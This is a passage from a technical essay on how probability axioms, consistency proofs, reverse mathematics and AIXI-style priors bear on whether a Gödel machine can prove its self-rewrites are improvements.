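Each step back from any object doubles the probability. No probability exceeds 1, so we must reach 0 after finitely many steps. The objects are therefore arranged exactly like the whole numbers. First-order axioms alone can't guarantee this, which is why Solovay's system in the first section could contain the statement that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 and still be consistent.

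We can add the usual axioms for addition and multiplication on these objects. A sentence S of arithmetic is then true exactly when "if all these axioms hold, then S" is valid. So no program can list all the valid sentences, because it would let us list all the truths of arithmetic, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

The argument relies on doubling a probability, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that. *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) obtains the same lower bounds on complexity for small fragments with neither addition nor multiplication. Speranski (2017) notes that several quantified probability logics are even more complex than the set of all truths of arithmetic.

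An agent that reasons in such a logic can still use correct axioms and trust its theorems, but it loses the guarantee that a proof exists. Even if a rewrite is better in every probability space that fits the agent's axioms, there may be no proof of this for the agent to find. As in arithmetic, adding axioms makes some of these cases provable, but never all of them.

I think this incompleteness matters little for a Gödel machine, because its axiom system A contains arithmetic and is incomplete anyway. Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* gives sound axioms for the general case and argues that they still capture much interesting reasoning about probability.

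### Defining probability inside mathematics

Textbooks work in a general mathematical system rather than a special logic of probability, and define a probability space as any set, collection of events and function that together satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms. An agent can do the same in second-order arithmetic, higher-order logic or set theory.

Sentences in second-order arithmetic are about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A set of numbers can code a real number, for example by listing which of its binary digits are 1, and it can code an infinite history of inputs in the same way. The system cannot refer directly to an arbitrary set of real numbers, so it must also use codes for events and random variables.

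Higher-order logic needs fewer codes because it has sentences about functions and functions of functions. A random variable is then a function, and expectation is a function from random variables to numbers. In set theory, all of these objects are sets. The definition of expected utility in Fallenstein and Soares's suggester-verifier agent is of this kind.

Speranski (2024) connects second-order arithmetic with one of the quantified logics, in which the quantifiers range over events. He considers a broad family of classes of probability spaces, which he calls analytical classes. For each one, a program can translate any sentence of the logic into a sentence of second-order arithmetic that is true exactly when the original holds in every space in the class. An agent can therefore translate a question about probability and try to prove the translated sentence from the axioms of second-order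 arithmetic. This will sometimes fail, because those axioms don't prove every true sentence.

| | Linear inequalities | First-order logic with probability | General mathematical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it express? | Bounds on the probabilities and expectations of finitely many events | Also claims about every object or every event | Also limits, integrals, programs and infinite histories |
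| Are the axioms complete? | Yes, every valid sentence has a proof | No, every sound system misses some valid sentences | No, if the system is consistent, it leaves some sentences undecided |
| Can a program decide the sentences? | Yes | No, it can't even list the valid ones | No, but it can list the theorems |

### Finite and unlimited lifetimes

For a Gödel machine with a known, finite lifetime, the linear inequalities are enough in principle. Its memory is finite, so if its inputs are finite too, it has finitely many possible histories, each with a total reward, and its expected utility is a finite sum. A claim that something holds "for some step t" becomes a long "or" sentence, with 15,596 parts for Schmidhuber's sample theorem about future inputs.

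The designer needs hardly any inequalities to describe even an M that contains every computable distribution, because any assignment of fractions to finitely many histories is computable.

In practice, such proofs would be far too long. If a machine has 80 steps left and receives one bit at each step, it has 2^80 possible input histories, or about 10^24. A system with quantifiers and induction can cover all of them in a few lines and reach the same answer as a finite calculation would. The proof in the previous section did this by reasoning about averages.

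Schmidhuber uses the finite lifetime to argue that Rice's theorem does not restrict a typical Gödel machine to proving trivial improvements. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. According to Schmidhuber, the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events during its life.

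If the lifetime has no known limit, the sum of rewards has no fixed number of terms. If the lifetime is infinite, each history is an infinite sequence, and there are too many histories to list. The agent then needs a general mathematical system to define the distribution over histories and the infinite sum. Second-order arithmetic is enough to code both for many environments.

The designer also has to choose a utility that stays finite. A common choice is to discount later rewards. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as one received a step earlier. All rewards after the first 50 steps then add at most 0.9^50/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.05, to the utility. If a rewrite gains at least 0.1 during those 50 steps, it is better overall, whatever happens later. The agent can compare the first 50 steps using linear inequalities, but it needs the richer system to define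 the infinite sum and prove the bound on later rewards.

### Utility as a definition and utility from preferences

In a Gödel machine, the designer defines u, and the machine proves which action has the higher value. Nothing in A explains why an agent should maximise an expectation. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason in 1944 with a theorem that derives utility from preferences.

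The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. Write p ≽ q if the agent considers lottery p at least as good as lottery q. A mixture αp + (1 − α)r gives the agent lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, lists the classical axioms:

- Comparability (usually called completeness): for any p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
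- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
- Independence: for 0 < α < 1, p ≽ q exactly if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a function u on the outcomes such that p ≽ q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q.

The proof constructs u by giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. Any other outcome gets the utility α for which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise. If our agent is indifferent between keeping 100 coins and having a 50% chance of 400 coins, then 100 coins have utility 0.5. The values 0, 0.5 and 1 are the earlier utilities 0, 10 and 20 on a different scale.

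By independence, the agent can replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent chance of the best outcome without making the lottery better or worse. This reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, equal to the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility. This sum is the lottery's expected utility. Since a higher chance of the best outcome is better, the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any other utility function v that represents the same preferences has the form v = au + b with a > 0.

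Independence is the most disputed of the axioms. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain 1 million to a lottery that gives them 1 million with probability 0.89, 5 million with probability 0.10 and nothing with probability 0.01. These people also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. No utility function produces both preferences, because the first requires 0.11u(1 million) to exceed 0.10u(5 million) + 0.01u(nothing), and the second requires the reverse.

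A designer could put the preference axioms into A and let the agent derive u, but A would also need axioms about particular preferences, such as the indifference between 100 coins and the 50% chance. Without them, the agent could prove that a utility function exists but not what its values are. Schmidhuber's u also assumes that the utility of a history is a sum of rewards for single steps, which the theorem doesn't show.

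### What machine-checked libraries contain

Mathematicians and computer scientists have written much of this theory in proof assistants, programs that implement a formal system and check proofs written in it. Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, and Lean uses dependent type theory.

Isabelle's standard library includes measure theory, on which Kolmogorov based probability. According to *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), the library represents a measure space as a set, a collection of its subsets, and a function that gives each of these subsets a size from 0 to infinity. A probability space is a measure space whose total size is 1.

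Other work in Isabelle formalizes calculations similar to an agent's. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) covers systems that move between states at random and collect rewards. It includes proofs that their expected rewards converge, so that the infinite sums have definite values. Proving convergence for expected rewards and for the probabilities of reaching a state was the hardest and slowest part of the work. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) presents a verified program for Markov decision processes, in which an agent also chooses actions. The program uses the rounded numbers that ordinary processors use.

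Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains the Lebesgue integral, which defines expectation, and a strong law of large numbers, which states that averages of many independent trials approach the expectation. Shum is using Mathlib to formalise a probability textbook with 81 definitions and 127 theorems. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) covers the library's Markov kernels, which assign a probability distribution to each state, for example over the next state.

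*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) added a theorem that an agent with an unlimited lifetime could use directly. The theorem takes the distribution of the first state and a rule for the distribution of each later state given the history so far, and provides a single distribution over infinite histories. A designer can therefore describe an environment step by step and obtain probabilities for events that depend on the whole future.

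Proof assistants don't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Shum therefore reviews each statement against the textbook after Lean has accepted the proof. Lean had accepted an early definition of variance that lacked a necessary condition. Work on the project also revealed a missing condition in one of the textbook's theorems about integrals.

A more serious case is Li's Lean formalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which covers finite sets of outcomes. Li replaces the classical continuity axiom with a stronger one. The printed axiom states that if lottery p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and another is strictly worse. Both mixtures must give p and r positive probability.

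This axiom fails when q is p. Suppose p is 400 coins for certain, r is no coins, and p ≻ r. The axiom then requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than p. But Li's version of independence for strict preferences makes p strictly better than every such mixture. The printed axioms therefore hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. Requiring p ≻ q and q ≻ r would remove the problem.

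The theorem is still valid with the printed axioms, since it covers any preferences that satisfy them, and Lean cannot detect that Li meant to describe other agents. But if A contained these axioms and the sentence "400 coins are better than none", the agent could derive a contradiction in a few lines and then prove any target theorem.

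## Why is adding the probability axioms thought to be safe?

Li's preference axioms contradict the harmless sentence "400 coins are better than none", so a designer has reason to ask whether the probability axioms could also cause a contradiction. Schmidhuber doesn't discuss this. He adds the traditional probability axioms, citing Kolmogorov's book, to make the axiom system A rich enough to prove target theorems. He points out that researchers already prove theorems about chance, and he argues that A can express their assumptions about the environment because otherwise nobody could write scientific papers about those assumptions.

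Human practice is good evidence that A can express the axioms, but weaker evidence that A remains consistent when they are added. A mathematician who derives a contradiction looks for the mistake, while a Gödel machine would use the contradiction to justify a rewrite. Adding even a true axiom can make a consistent system inconsistent, as adding "T is consistent" does to Solovay's system T. Still, there is a good argument, starting from Kolmogorov's work, that the probability axioms are safe to add.

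### A space with one outcome

One way to show that axioms are consistent is to describe something of which they are all true. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, the English translation of his 1933 book, does this with a space Ω that has a single outcome. It has two events, Ω itself and the empty event, which never happens. He sets P(Ω) = 1 and P(empty) = 0. The three axioms then hold:

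1. Both probabilities are at least 0.
2. P(Ω) is 1.
3. In a sequence of events that exclude one another, Ω appears at most once. If it appears, both sides of the addition rule are 1, and otherwise both are 0.

Kolmogorov splits the third axiom into the addition rule for two events and an axiom of continuity. Under the axiom of continuity, if each event in an infinite sequence contains the next and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities must approach 0. In a finite space this follows from the other axioms, because the events can shrink only finitely many times before they reach the empty event.

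In an infinite space, continuity is an extra assumption. Kolmogorov admits that he adopts it "arbitrarily", because researchers have found it useful. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, notes that all theorists accept the addition rule for finitely many events but disagree about whether it is correct for infinite sequences. A proof of consistency doesn't settle that disagreement.

The one-outcome space is too small for an agent. All its probabilities are 0 or 1, so it doesn't satisfy all the axioms if A also contains the environment axiom "the probability of winning is 0.4".

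### Probability as a sum of weights

Kolmogorov constructs finite spaces by giving each outcome a weight. The weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and P(E) is the sum of the weights of the outcomes in E. For the gamble, the weights are 0.4 for winning and 0.6 for losing.

The axioms are now theorems about sums. A sum of non-negative numbers is non-negative, and the sum of all the weights is 1. If two events share no outcome, adding their sums counts each weight once, which gives the sum for "one or the other". If the weights are fractions, Peano arithmetic can prove these theorems, because it can represent a fraction as a pair of whole numbers.

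Suppose that someone nevertheless derived 0 = 1 from Peano arithmetic and the probability axioms for such a space. We could convert the derivation as follows:

1. Replace every expression P(E) by the corresponding sum of weights.
2. Wherever the derivation uses a probability axiom, insert the arithmetical proof of the fact about sums.
3. Keep all the other steps.

The last line, 0 = 1, doesn't mention P, so it stays the same. The result is a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic alone. So adding the probability axioms can't make arithmetic inconsistent if it wasn't already.

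### Conservative extensions

Logicians call an enlarged system a conservative extension of the old one if it proves no new sentences in the old language. Adding P to Peano arithmetic in this way is an example, since we can convert any proof of a sentence that doesn't mention P into a proof in Peano arithmetic. A conservative extension of a consistent system is consistent, because an inconsistent extension would prove 0 = 1, which is a sentence in the old language, so the old system would prove it too.

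The extension can still be useful. It has new theorems in the new language, such as comparisons of expected utility, and a definition can make proofs much shorter.

Definitions of probability in set theory are safe for the same reason. In Mizar's *Kolmogorov's Zero-one Law*, a machine-checked proof, the theorems apply to any non-empty set Ω and any probability P on a suitable collection of its subsets, so they need no new axioms. An agent that defines probability in ZFC still depends on ZFC being consistent. *The Principles of Probability* (2025), which develops probability on top of ZFC, states this assumption explicitly.

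### What infinite histories require

ZFC is far stronger than an agent needs for probability. But a list of weights for the possible histories isn't enough for an agent with an unlimited lifetime. In an infinite sequence of coin flips, every history has probability 0, so adding up the weights of the histories in an event can't give the event's probability if that probability is above 0.

Kolmogorov starts instead with simpler events, such as those that depend on finitely many flips, and extends P to all events built from them with "not" and infinite "or". He proves that there is exactly one way to do this. He calls the added events "ideal" because they may correspond to nothing observable. He argues that if reasoning about ideal events yields a probability for an actual event, it can't conflict with the event's original probability. This resembles a conservative extension, but his proof relies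 on set theory.

Reverse mathematics studies how much of that set theory is necessary. Its practitioners choose a weak base system, look for an axiom that proves a given theorem, and then try to prove the axiom from the theorem. If they succeed, the theorem is equivalent to that axiom over the base system. The usual base system is RCA₀, a part of second-order arithmetic that guarantees the existence of only those sets whose members a program can decide. According to *On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (2018), many theorems are equivalent to one of five standard systems, but measure theory led Yu and Simpson to a sixth, WWKL₀.

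WWKL₀ adds an axiom called weak weak König's lemma to RCA₀. The axiom can be described using a machine that receives one random bit at each step and stops after certain sequences of bits. Under this axiom, if the machine stops on every infinite sequence of bits, the probability that it is still running after n steps approaches 0 as n grows. This is Kolmogorov's axiom of continuity for one kind of event. The stronger system WKL₀ has an axiom which implies that, under the same condition, the machine stops within some fixed number of steps on every sequence.

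Brown, Giusto and Simpson (1998), in *Vitali's Theorem and WWKL*, building on Yu and Simpson's results, prove that two other statements are equivalent to this axiom over RCA₀:

- Probability is countably additive on open events. (An open event is one that finitely many observations can confirm.)
- If a sequence of intervals covers all the numbers from 0 to 1, their lengths add up to at least 1.

The statement about intervals needs an axiom, even though it looks obvious, because RCA₀ cannot prove it. RCA₀ allows the only real numbers to be those that a program can compute. The statement then fails, because a program can list intervals that cover every number from 0 to 1 but have a total length below 1.

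RCA₀ proves countable additivity for disjoint open sets of numbers between 0 and 1. But Brown and colleagues report that for infinite sequences of coin flips, even finite additivity for disjoint open events is equivalent to weak weak König's lemma. This matters for a Gödel machine because its inputs are sequences of bits.

### Comparing probabilities without calculating them

We need a stronger axiom if every open event is to have a number as its probability. Suppose we flip a fair coin until the first head, and let U be the event that this head comes at a flip n for which the n-th program in a list of all programs halts. The first head comes at flip n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so P(U) is the sum of 1/2ⁿ over all such n. The n-th binary digit of P(U) is therefore 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and no program can compute all these digits.

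RCA₀ can't prove that such numbers exist. ACA₀ can, because it guarantees that every set of whole numbers defined by a formula about whole numbers exists. Brown and colleagues note that the statement "P(U) exists for every open U" is equivalent to ACA₀. To work in RCA₀ without this statement, they read "P(U) ≤ P(V)" as a comparison of lower estimates, meaning that for every lower estimate of P(U), some lower estimate of P(V) is at least as high, up to any small error. This suits a Gödel machine, which only has to prove which of two utilities is higher.

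In *The Reverse Mathematics of Analytic Measurability*, Aguilera, Kouptchinsky and Yokoyama (2026) found a similar gap among much stronger axiom systems. They studied analytic sets, which are the continuous images of Borel sets. Borel sets are built from open sets with "not" and infinite "or". Adding a form of induction to the system ATR₀ is enough to prove that any analytic set can be enclosed between an inner and an outer set of almost the same size. Proving that the analytic set's size exists as a number takes a stronger axiom, Π¹₁-comprehension.

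| System | What it proves about probability | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | Countable additivity for non-overlapping open sets of numbers between 0 and 1 | Consistent if primitive recursive arithmetic is |
| WWKL₀ | Countable additivity for all open events | Consistent if primitive recursive arithmetic is |
| ACA₀ | Every open event has a probability | Consistent if Peano arithmetic is |
| ATR₀ | Every Borel event has a probability | Stronger than ACA₀ |
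| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Every analytic event has a probability | Stronger than ATR₀ |

Theorems about limits also require axioms of different strengths. The monotone convergence theorem lets an agent find the expectation of a limit when its approximations only increase. *Algorithmic randomness, reverse mathematics, and the dominated convergence theorem* (2011) credits Yu with showing that one version of it is equivalent to weak weak König's lemma. A version of the dominated convergence theorem, which also covers approximations that go up and down, requires ACA₀. Applied to constant functions, it implies that every bounded increasing sequence of fractions has a limit, which RCA₀ can't prove.

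The strong law of large numbers also involves ACA₀. Its proofs use Kronecker's lemma, which derives the convergence of averages from the convergence of a series. *A finitary Kronecker's lemma and large deviations in the Strong Law* (2024) proves that the existence of rates for the lemma is equivalent to ACA₀.

### How little the weak systems assume

Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, is a very weak theory of the functions a program can compute using loops whose length is fixed before they start. Harvey Friedman proved that if WKL₀ proves a sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a program can check the rest, then PRA proves it too. The sentence 0 = 1 counts as one of these. WWKL₀ is weaker than WKL₀, so if countable additivity on open events led to a contradiction, PRA would already be inconsistent.

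Wilfried Sieg later found a mechanical procedure for the conversion. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) explains that the procedure turns a WKL₀ proof of such a sentence into a PRA proof of the same sentence. It plays the same role for infinite sequences of coin flips as replacing P by sums does for finite spaces.

ACA₀ is conservative over Peano arithmetic for sentences about whole numbers. If Peano arithmetic doesn't prove such a sentence S, there is a structure in which Peano's axioms are true and S is false. We can add to this structure every set of its numbers that can be defined by a formula about numbers. The axioms of ACA₀ are then true, and S is still false, so ACA₀ doesn't prove S either.

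These results also bear on David Hilbert's hope of justifying reasoning about the infinite by finite methods, an old debate in the foundations of mathematics. Gödel's theorems rule this out in general, but Simpson argues that the theorem about WKL₀ achieves part of it. *From foundations to applications* (2026) describes disagreements about whether PRA is the right standard of finite reasoning. Georg Kreisel argued that Peano arithmetic should also count as finite reasoning, while Ganea considers that even PRA allows too much. A Gödel machine already contains the standard axioms of arithmetic, so its designer doesn't have to settle the question.

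*Representations in Measure Theory* (2019) raises a more practical objection. The weak systems reason about codes for measurable functions, including random variables. We can't know that their results have the same scope as ordinary measure theory without a guarantee that every such function has a code, and second-order arithmetic apparently can't provide one. The objection has less force for an agent whose designer gives it codes for its environment and utility function, but it still applies to a general theorem about every possible utility function.

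Some probability theory doesn't need countable additivity. *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (Neri, Oliva and Pischke, 2026) uses formal systems that assume only the finite addition rule, and extracts computable bounds from proofs that don't state any. For example, from a proof that an agent's average reward converges with probability 1, one can often extract a number N for any chosen length, tolerance and probability below 1. With at least the chosen probability, the average then varies by no more than the tolerance over some stretch of the chosen length that starts no later than step N.

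Neri and colleagues also allow proofs to use a principle of "uniform boundedness", from which they derive countable additivity. Although the principle is false in ordinary set theory, the bounds extracted from these proofs are correct, even in spaces where countable additivity fails. They describe this as a type of conservativity result, but it covers only the bounds. If A contains ZFC, adding the principle as an axiom would make A inconsistent.

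### When the numbers contradict each other

The safety argument covers the general axioms and any probabilities that a designer calculates from weights. It doesn't cover numbers that the designer enters directly as axioms. Suppose A contains three claims about events X and Y:

- P(X) = 0.6
- P(Y) = 0.6
- P(X and Y) = 0.1

Each pair of claims is consistent. The first two allow any overlap from 0.2 to 0.6, and either of them is compatible with an overlap of 0.1 if the other event is less likely. All three together lead to a contradiction:

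1. P(X and not-Y) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, by the addition rule.
2. P(Y and not-X) = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, by the addition rule.
3. P(X or Y) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1, by the addition rule.
4. P(neither) = 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, because P(Ω) = 1.
5. P(neither) ≥ 0, because no probability is negative.

The University of Rhode Island's *Elements of Probability Theory* provides a shortcut to line 3 by giving its formula, P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y), as an immediate consequence of the axioms.

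Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so A proves every sentence, including the target theorem for every candidate program. The proof of the contradiction is only a few lines long, and Schmidhuber's searcher gives more time to short proof techniques, so the machine may install an arbitrary program long before it finds a real proof that some other program is an improvement.

X and Y divide the outcomes into four groups, and the three claims require these groups to have weights of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.1. The conversion into arithmetic fails here because a weight cannot be negative. The designer can avoid the problem by choosing non-negative weights first and calculating the probabilities from them, or by running the decision procedure for linear inequalities on the claims, which would reject these three.

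Turning the claims into a definition helps only if some distribution satisfies it. Suppose A defines M as the set of all distributions that satisfy the three claims. No distribution does, so M is empty. This definition causes no contradiction, but every sentence that begins "for every μ in M" is true, because no μ in M could make it false. An agent whose target theorem has this form could justify any rewrite, even though its A is consistent. A designer should therefore also require a proof that M has at least one member. In this example, ZFC proves that M has none.

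Schmidhuber's claim of "no fundamental problem" is correct for the general axioms, because probability can be defined and these axioms proved using the arithmetic or set theory already in A. The claim doesn't hold for the environment axioms, because a designer can create a contradiction with three plausible numbers. Changing the overlap from 0.1 to 0.3 removes the contradiction, but the agent can't determine from the general axioms whether 0.3 is correct.

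## What do the probability axioms leave unsettled?

Kolmogorov deliberately left open numbers such as the probability that a coin lands heads. Right after showing that his axioms are consistent, he notes that they are incomplete, because different problems call for different probability spaces. The axioms hold for both a fair coin and a biased one, so nobody can use them to prove that a coin is fair.

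An agent with only the probability axioms can prove some target theorems. For example, if one gamble pays a coin more than another whatever happens, its expectation is a coin higher under every distribution. But most decisions involve a gain in some outcomes and a loss in others, so the comparison depends on probabilities that only the environment axioms can supply.

### Wide and narrow sets of environments

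A target theorem must hold for every distribution μ in Schmidhuber's set M. Enlarging M can remove target theorems but cannot add any, since a theorem that holds for every member of the enlarged set also holds for every member of the original.

One of his examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of gasoline an hour, searches for hidden depots and earns reward in proportion to its lifetime. Suppose its present program will drive to a depot that certainly holds 5 litres. A candidate program will drive to a place that may have a depot with 10 litres or may have nothing. Let a litre last exactly an hour, and ignore the fuel for the drive. There are two distributions:

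- Under μ1, the second depot exists with probability 0.8, so the candidate is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 hours.
- Under μ2, it exists with probability 0.3, so the candidate is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours.

The present program is worth 5 hours under both distributions. If M contains only μ1, the target theorem reduces to 8 > 5, which the robot can prove. If M contains both distributions, the theorem also requires 3 > 5, so it is false. The present program is not better for every μ in M either, because it is worse under μ1. The robot keeps its present program only because that program is already installed. With the same M, it would have kept the other program if the designer had started it with that one.

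The widest sets that Schmidhuber mentions contain all computable distributions, or even all limit-computable ones. (A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it, even if the program can never determine how close the latest guess is.) With such an M, the machine can't learn from experience which outputs will be rewarded. For any history, some computable distribution predicts that history perfectly and then assigns rewards to what the present program would do next, while another predicts it equally well and assigns them to what the candidate would do. So no target theorem holds throughout M for a rewrite that changes the machine's outputs while there are still external rewards to come. The machine can still prove the value of rewrites that leave every output the same and reduce internal penalties, such as a utility deduction for each instruction.

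The Speed Prior is a single distribution over environments, so the robot no longer has to satisfy every member of a large set. Schmidhuber uses it in the gasoline example and notes that it allows a computable strategy for near-optimal prediction. But the designer has to believe that the real environment is quick to compute.

Markov axioms require the current input to identify the environment's state. If there are also finitely many states, a table of probabilities describes everything the environment can do. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) notes that planning with such a table takes only polynomial time, but that planning becomes undecidable when inputs don't identify the state. For example, two places in a desert may look the same to a robot. The designer also needs to know the table, or at least have bounds or weights for the possible tables.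 A finite record of visits can't rule out any table whose probabilities are all above 0.

The narrowest option is to assume an environment that is completely predictable and known in advance. Every comparison is then a calculation, but a single unexpected observation makes A inconsistent. Suppose the axioms imply that the input at step 500 is 0, and the machine observes a 1. The observation becomes a theorem that contradicts the axioms, so A now proves every sentence. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid this, because an unexpected observation need not contradict a prediction made with probability below 1.

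### Weighting the environments

If a designer gives each member of M a weight, the set becomes a single distribution. Let w be the weight of μ1 in the gasoline example. The candidate is then worth

8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

hours, which is more than 5 if w is above 0.4. With w = 0.5, the robot can prove the target theorem. With w = 0.3, it can prove the opposite. Both weights satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms.

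Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to choose the weights, which AIXI also uses. A universal computer, one that can run any program, receives random bits as input. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. Each n-bit program that produces such output adds 1/2^n to this probability. The choice of computer affects the prior, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another.

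For pure prediction, this choice matters less as data accumulate. If a computable distribution generates the data, Solomonoff's predictions converge to the correct ones. Leike and Hutter cite a bound on the number of errors. If a predictor that knows the true distribution makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a number on the order of √E.

A poor choice of weights can harm an agent more than a predictor, and the harm can be permanent, because an agent's actions determine which data it gets. The robot with w = 0.3 drives to the known depot and may never find out whether the other one exists. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI explores too little to get rid of its prior's bias, so its performance doesn't always approach the best possible.

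### Comparing AIXI's values

A program can approach Solomonoff's probability of x from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 1/2^n whenever an n-bit program produces x. It cannot determine how much is still to be added. If the probability of x is above 0.1, an agent can therefore prove this by running programs until the total passes 0.1, but there may be no proof that the probability is below 0.1, even when it is.

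A prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, so its approximations can go up as well as down. Leike and Hutter prove that these predictions are limit computable but that no program can compute them to a chosen precision. AIXI's expected rewards are limit computable too.

They also prove that no program computes AIXI's choices, whichever universal computer defines the prior. If a program did, an environment could run the same program, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and give reward 1 forever once the agent deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight v in the prior. AIXI follows the program and keeps getting reward 0, so its expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, eventually falls below v. But deviating would give an expected reward of at least v, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes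 its choices.

Even proving which of two values is higher can be impossible, as another of Leike and Hutter's constructions shows. After a signal that encodes a number n, the agent chooses between two actions. Action α gives reward 1/2 at every later step. Action β gives reward 1 at every later step if the n-th program in some list halts. If that program never halts, the environment eventually stops after β, and the agent gets nothing. Leike and Hutter define a universal prior that gives this environment weight 1/2 and adds an ordinary universal prior with weight 1/8. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

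- If the n-th program halts, β is better by at least 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/8 = 1/8.
- If it never halts, α is better by at least 1/2 × 1/2 − 0 − 1/8 = 1/8.

The two actions are never close to a tie, but no program can choose the better one for every n. Such a program would decide which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

The same argument shows that if A is sound, then for some n it proves neither comparison. Otherwise a program could decide whether the n-th program halts by searching A's proofs until it found one comparison or the other. For each such n, the n-th program never halts, since A can prove that a halting program halts by tracing its run. Action α is therefore better by at least 1/8, but a machine whose present program would take β can't prove it.

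A single computable environment is much easier to handle. Leike and Hutter show that if it never stops producing inputs and the discounting is computable, a program can find actions as close to optimal as one likes. Comparisons are also easier to prove. The agent calculates both values with increasing precision until their ranges no longer overlap, for instance when one lies between 4.9 and 5.0 and the other between 5.1 and 5.2. This eventually happens whenever the values differ, so every true strict inequality has a proof.

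If the values are equal, the ranges overlap forever. The relaxed target theorem with ≥ is then true but may have no proof. The agent loses little without a proof, because the rewrite would bring no benefit.

### Expected utilities that don't exist

In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until the first head. If it comes at flip n, the player wins 2^n coins. With one unit of utility per coin, the expected utility is

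1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Adding one coin to every prize makes the game better in every outcome, but the expectation is still infinite, so the strict target theorem is false. If the player instead loses 2^n coins whenever n is odd, the expected gains and the expected losses are both infinite, and the overall expectation is undefined.

Some formal systems give every expression a value and set an undefined expectation to 0. An agent using such a system could prove that getting one coin for certain is better than playing this last game, merely because of that convention.

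The same problem can arise outside gambling. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent whose prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a positive lower bound that a program can calculate from the environment's description. The agent's utility depends only on its inputs and has no upper limit, and a program can find inputs that guarantee a utility above any given number. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined. If the utility also has no lower limit, and a program can similarly find arbitrarily bad inputs, the expected utility is always undefined.

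The proof finds environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink:

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in a list prints before halting. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. In other words, short programs can print numbers too large for any computable function to keep up with.
2. For each program that prints a number N, there is an environment that reproduces the agent's inputs so far and then supplies inputs worth at least N.
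3. A program can calculate a lower bound on the probability of each such environment, so the largest value of 1 divided by this bound among the first n is a computable function of n.
4. By step 1, B(n) is greater than this function infinitely often. For infinitely many environments, the utility times the probability is therefore at least 1, and the sum has no finite value.

The environments in this proof ignore the agent's actions, so they add the same amount to every policy. Subtracting that amount doesn't settle which policy is better, because some only slightly more complex environments give equally enormous utility only if the agent rewrites itself, and others only if it doesn't.

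Many Gödel machines avoid the problem. Schmidhuber's robot lives for at most 100 years, and if it stores each reward in a fixed number of bits, each reward has a maximum, so the total does too. But he also allows machines that can extend their lifetime, which is unknown in advance. Without a limit on the lifetime or a discount on later rewards, the total can grow indefinitely.

De Blanc suggests that bounding the utility may be the simplest remedy. Leike and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factors with a finite sum. Discounting alone isn't enough, because rewards might grow faster than the discount reduces them. If the discount divides the reward at step n by 2^n, a reward of 4^n is still worth 2^n.

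Bounds guarantee that the expectation exists, but the designer has to choose them. If no St Petersburg prize can exceed 1,024 coins, the first ten terms of the sum add up to 10 and the rest add 1, so the game is worth 11 coins. If the limit is 2^20 coins, the game is worth 21. An agent choosing between the game and a certain 15 coins will prove that it should take the coins under the lower limit and play under the higher one.

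De Blanc also mentions using fewer environments, a utility that depends on more than the agent's inputs, or an uncomputable utility. An uncomputable utility might, for example, value a sequence of inputs by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but its expectation is finite. It would suit a proof-based agent badly because no program can compute the values that the agent needs to compare.

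### Real improvements without proofs

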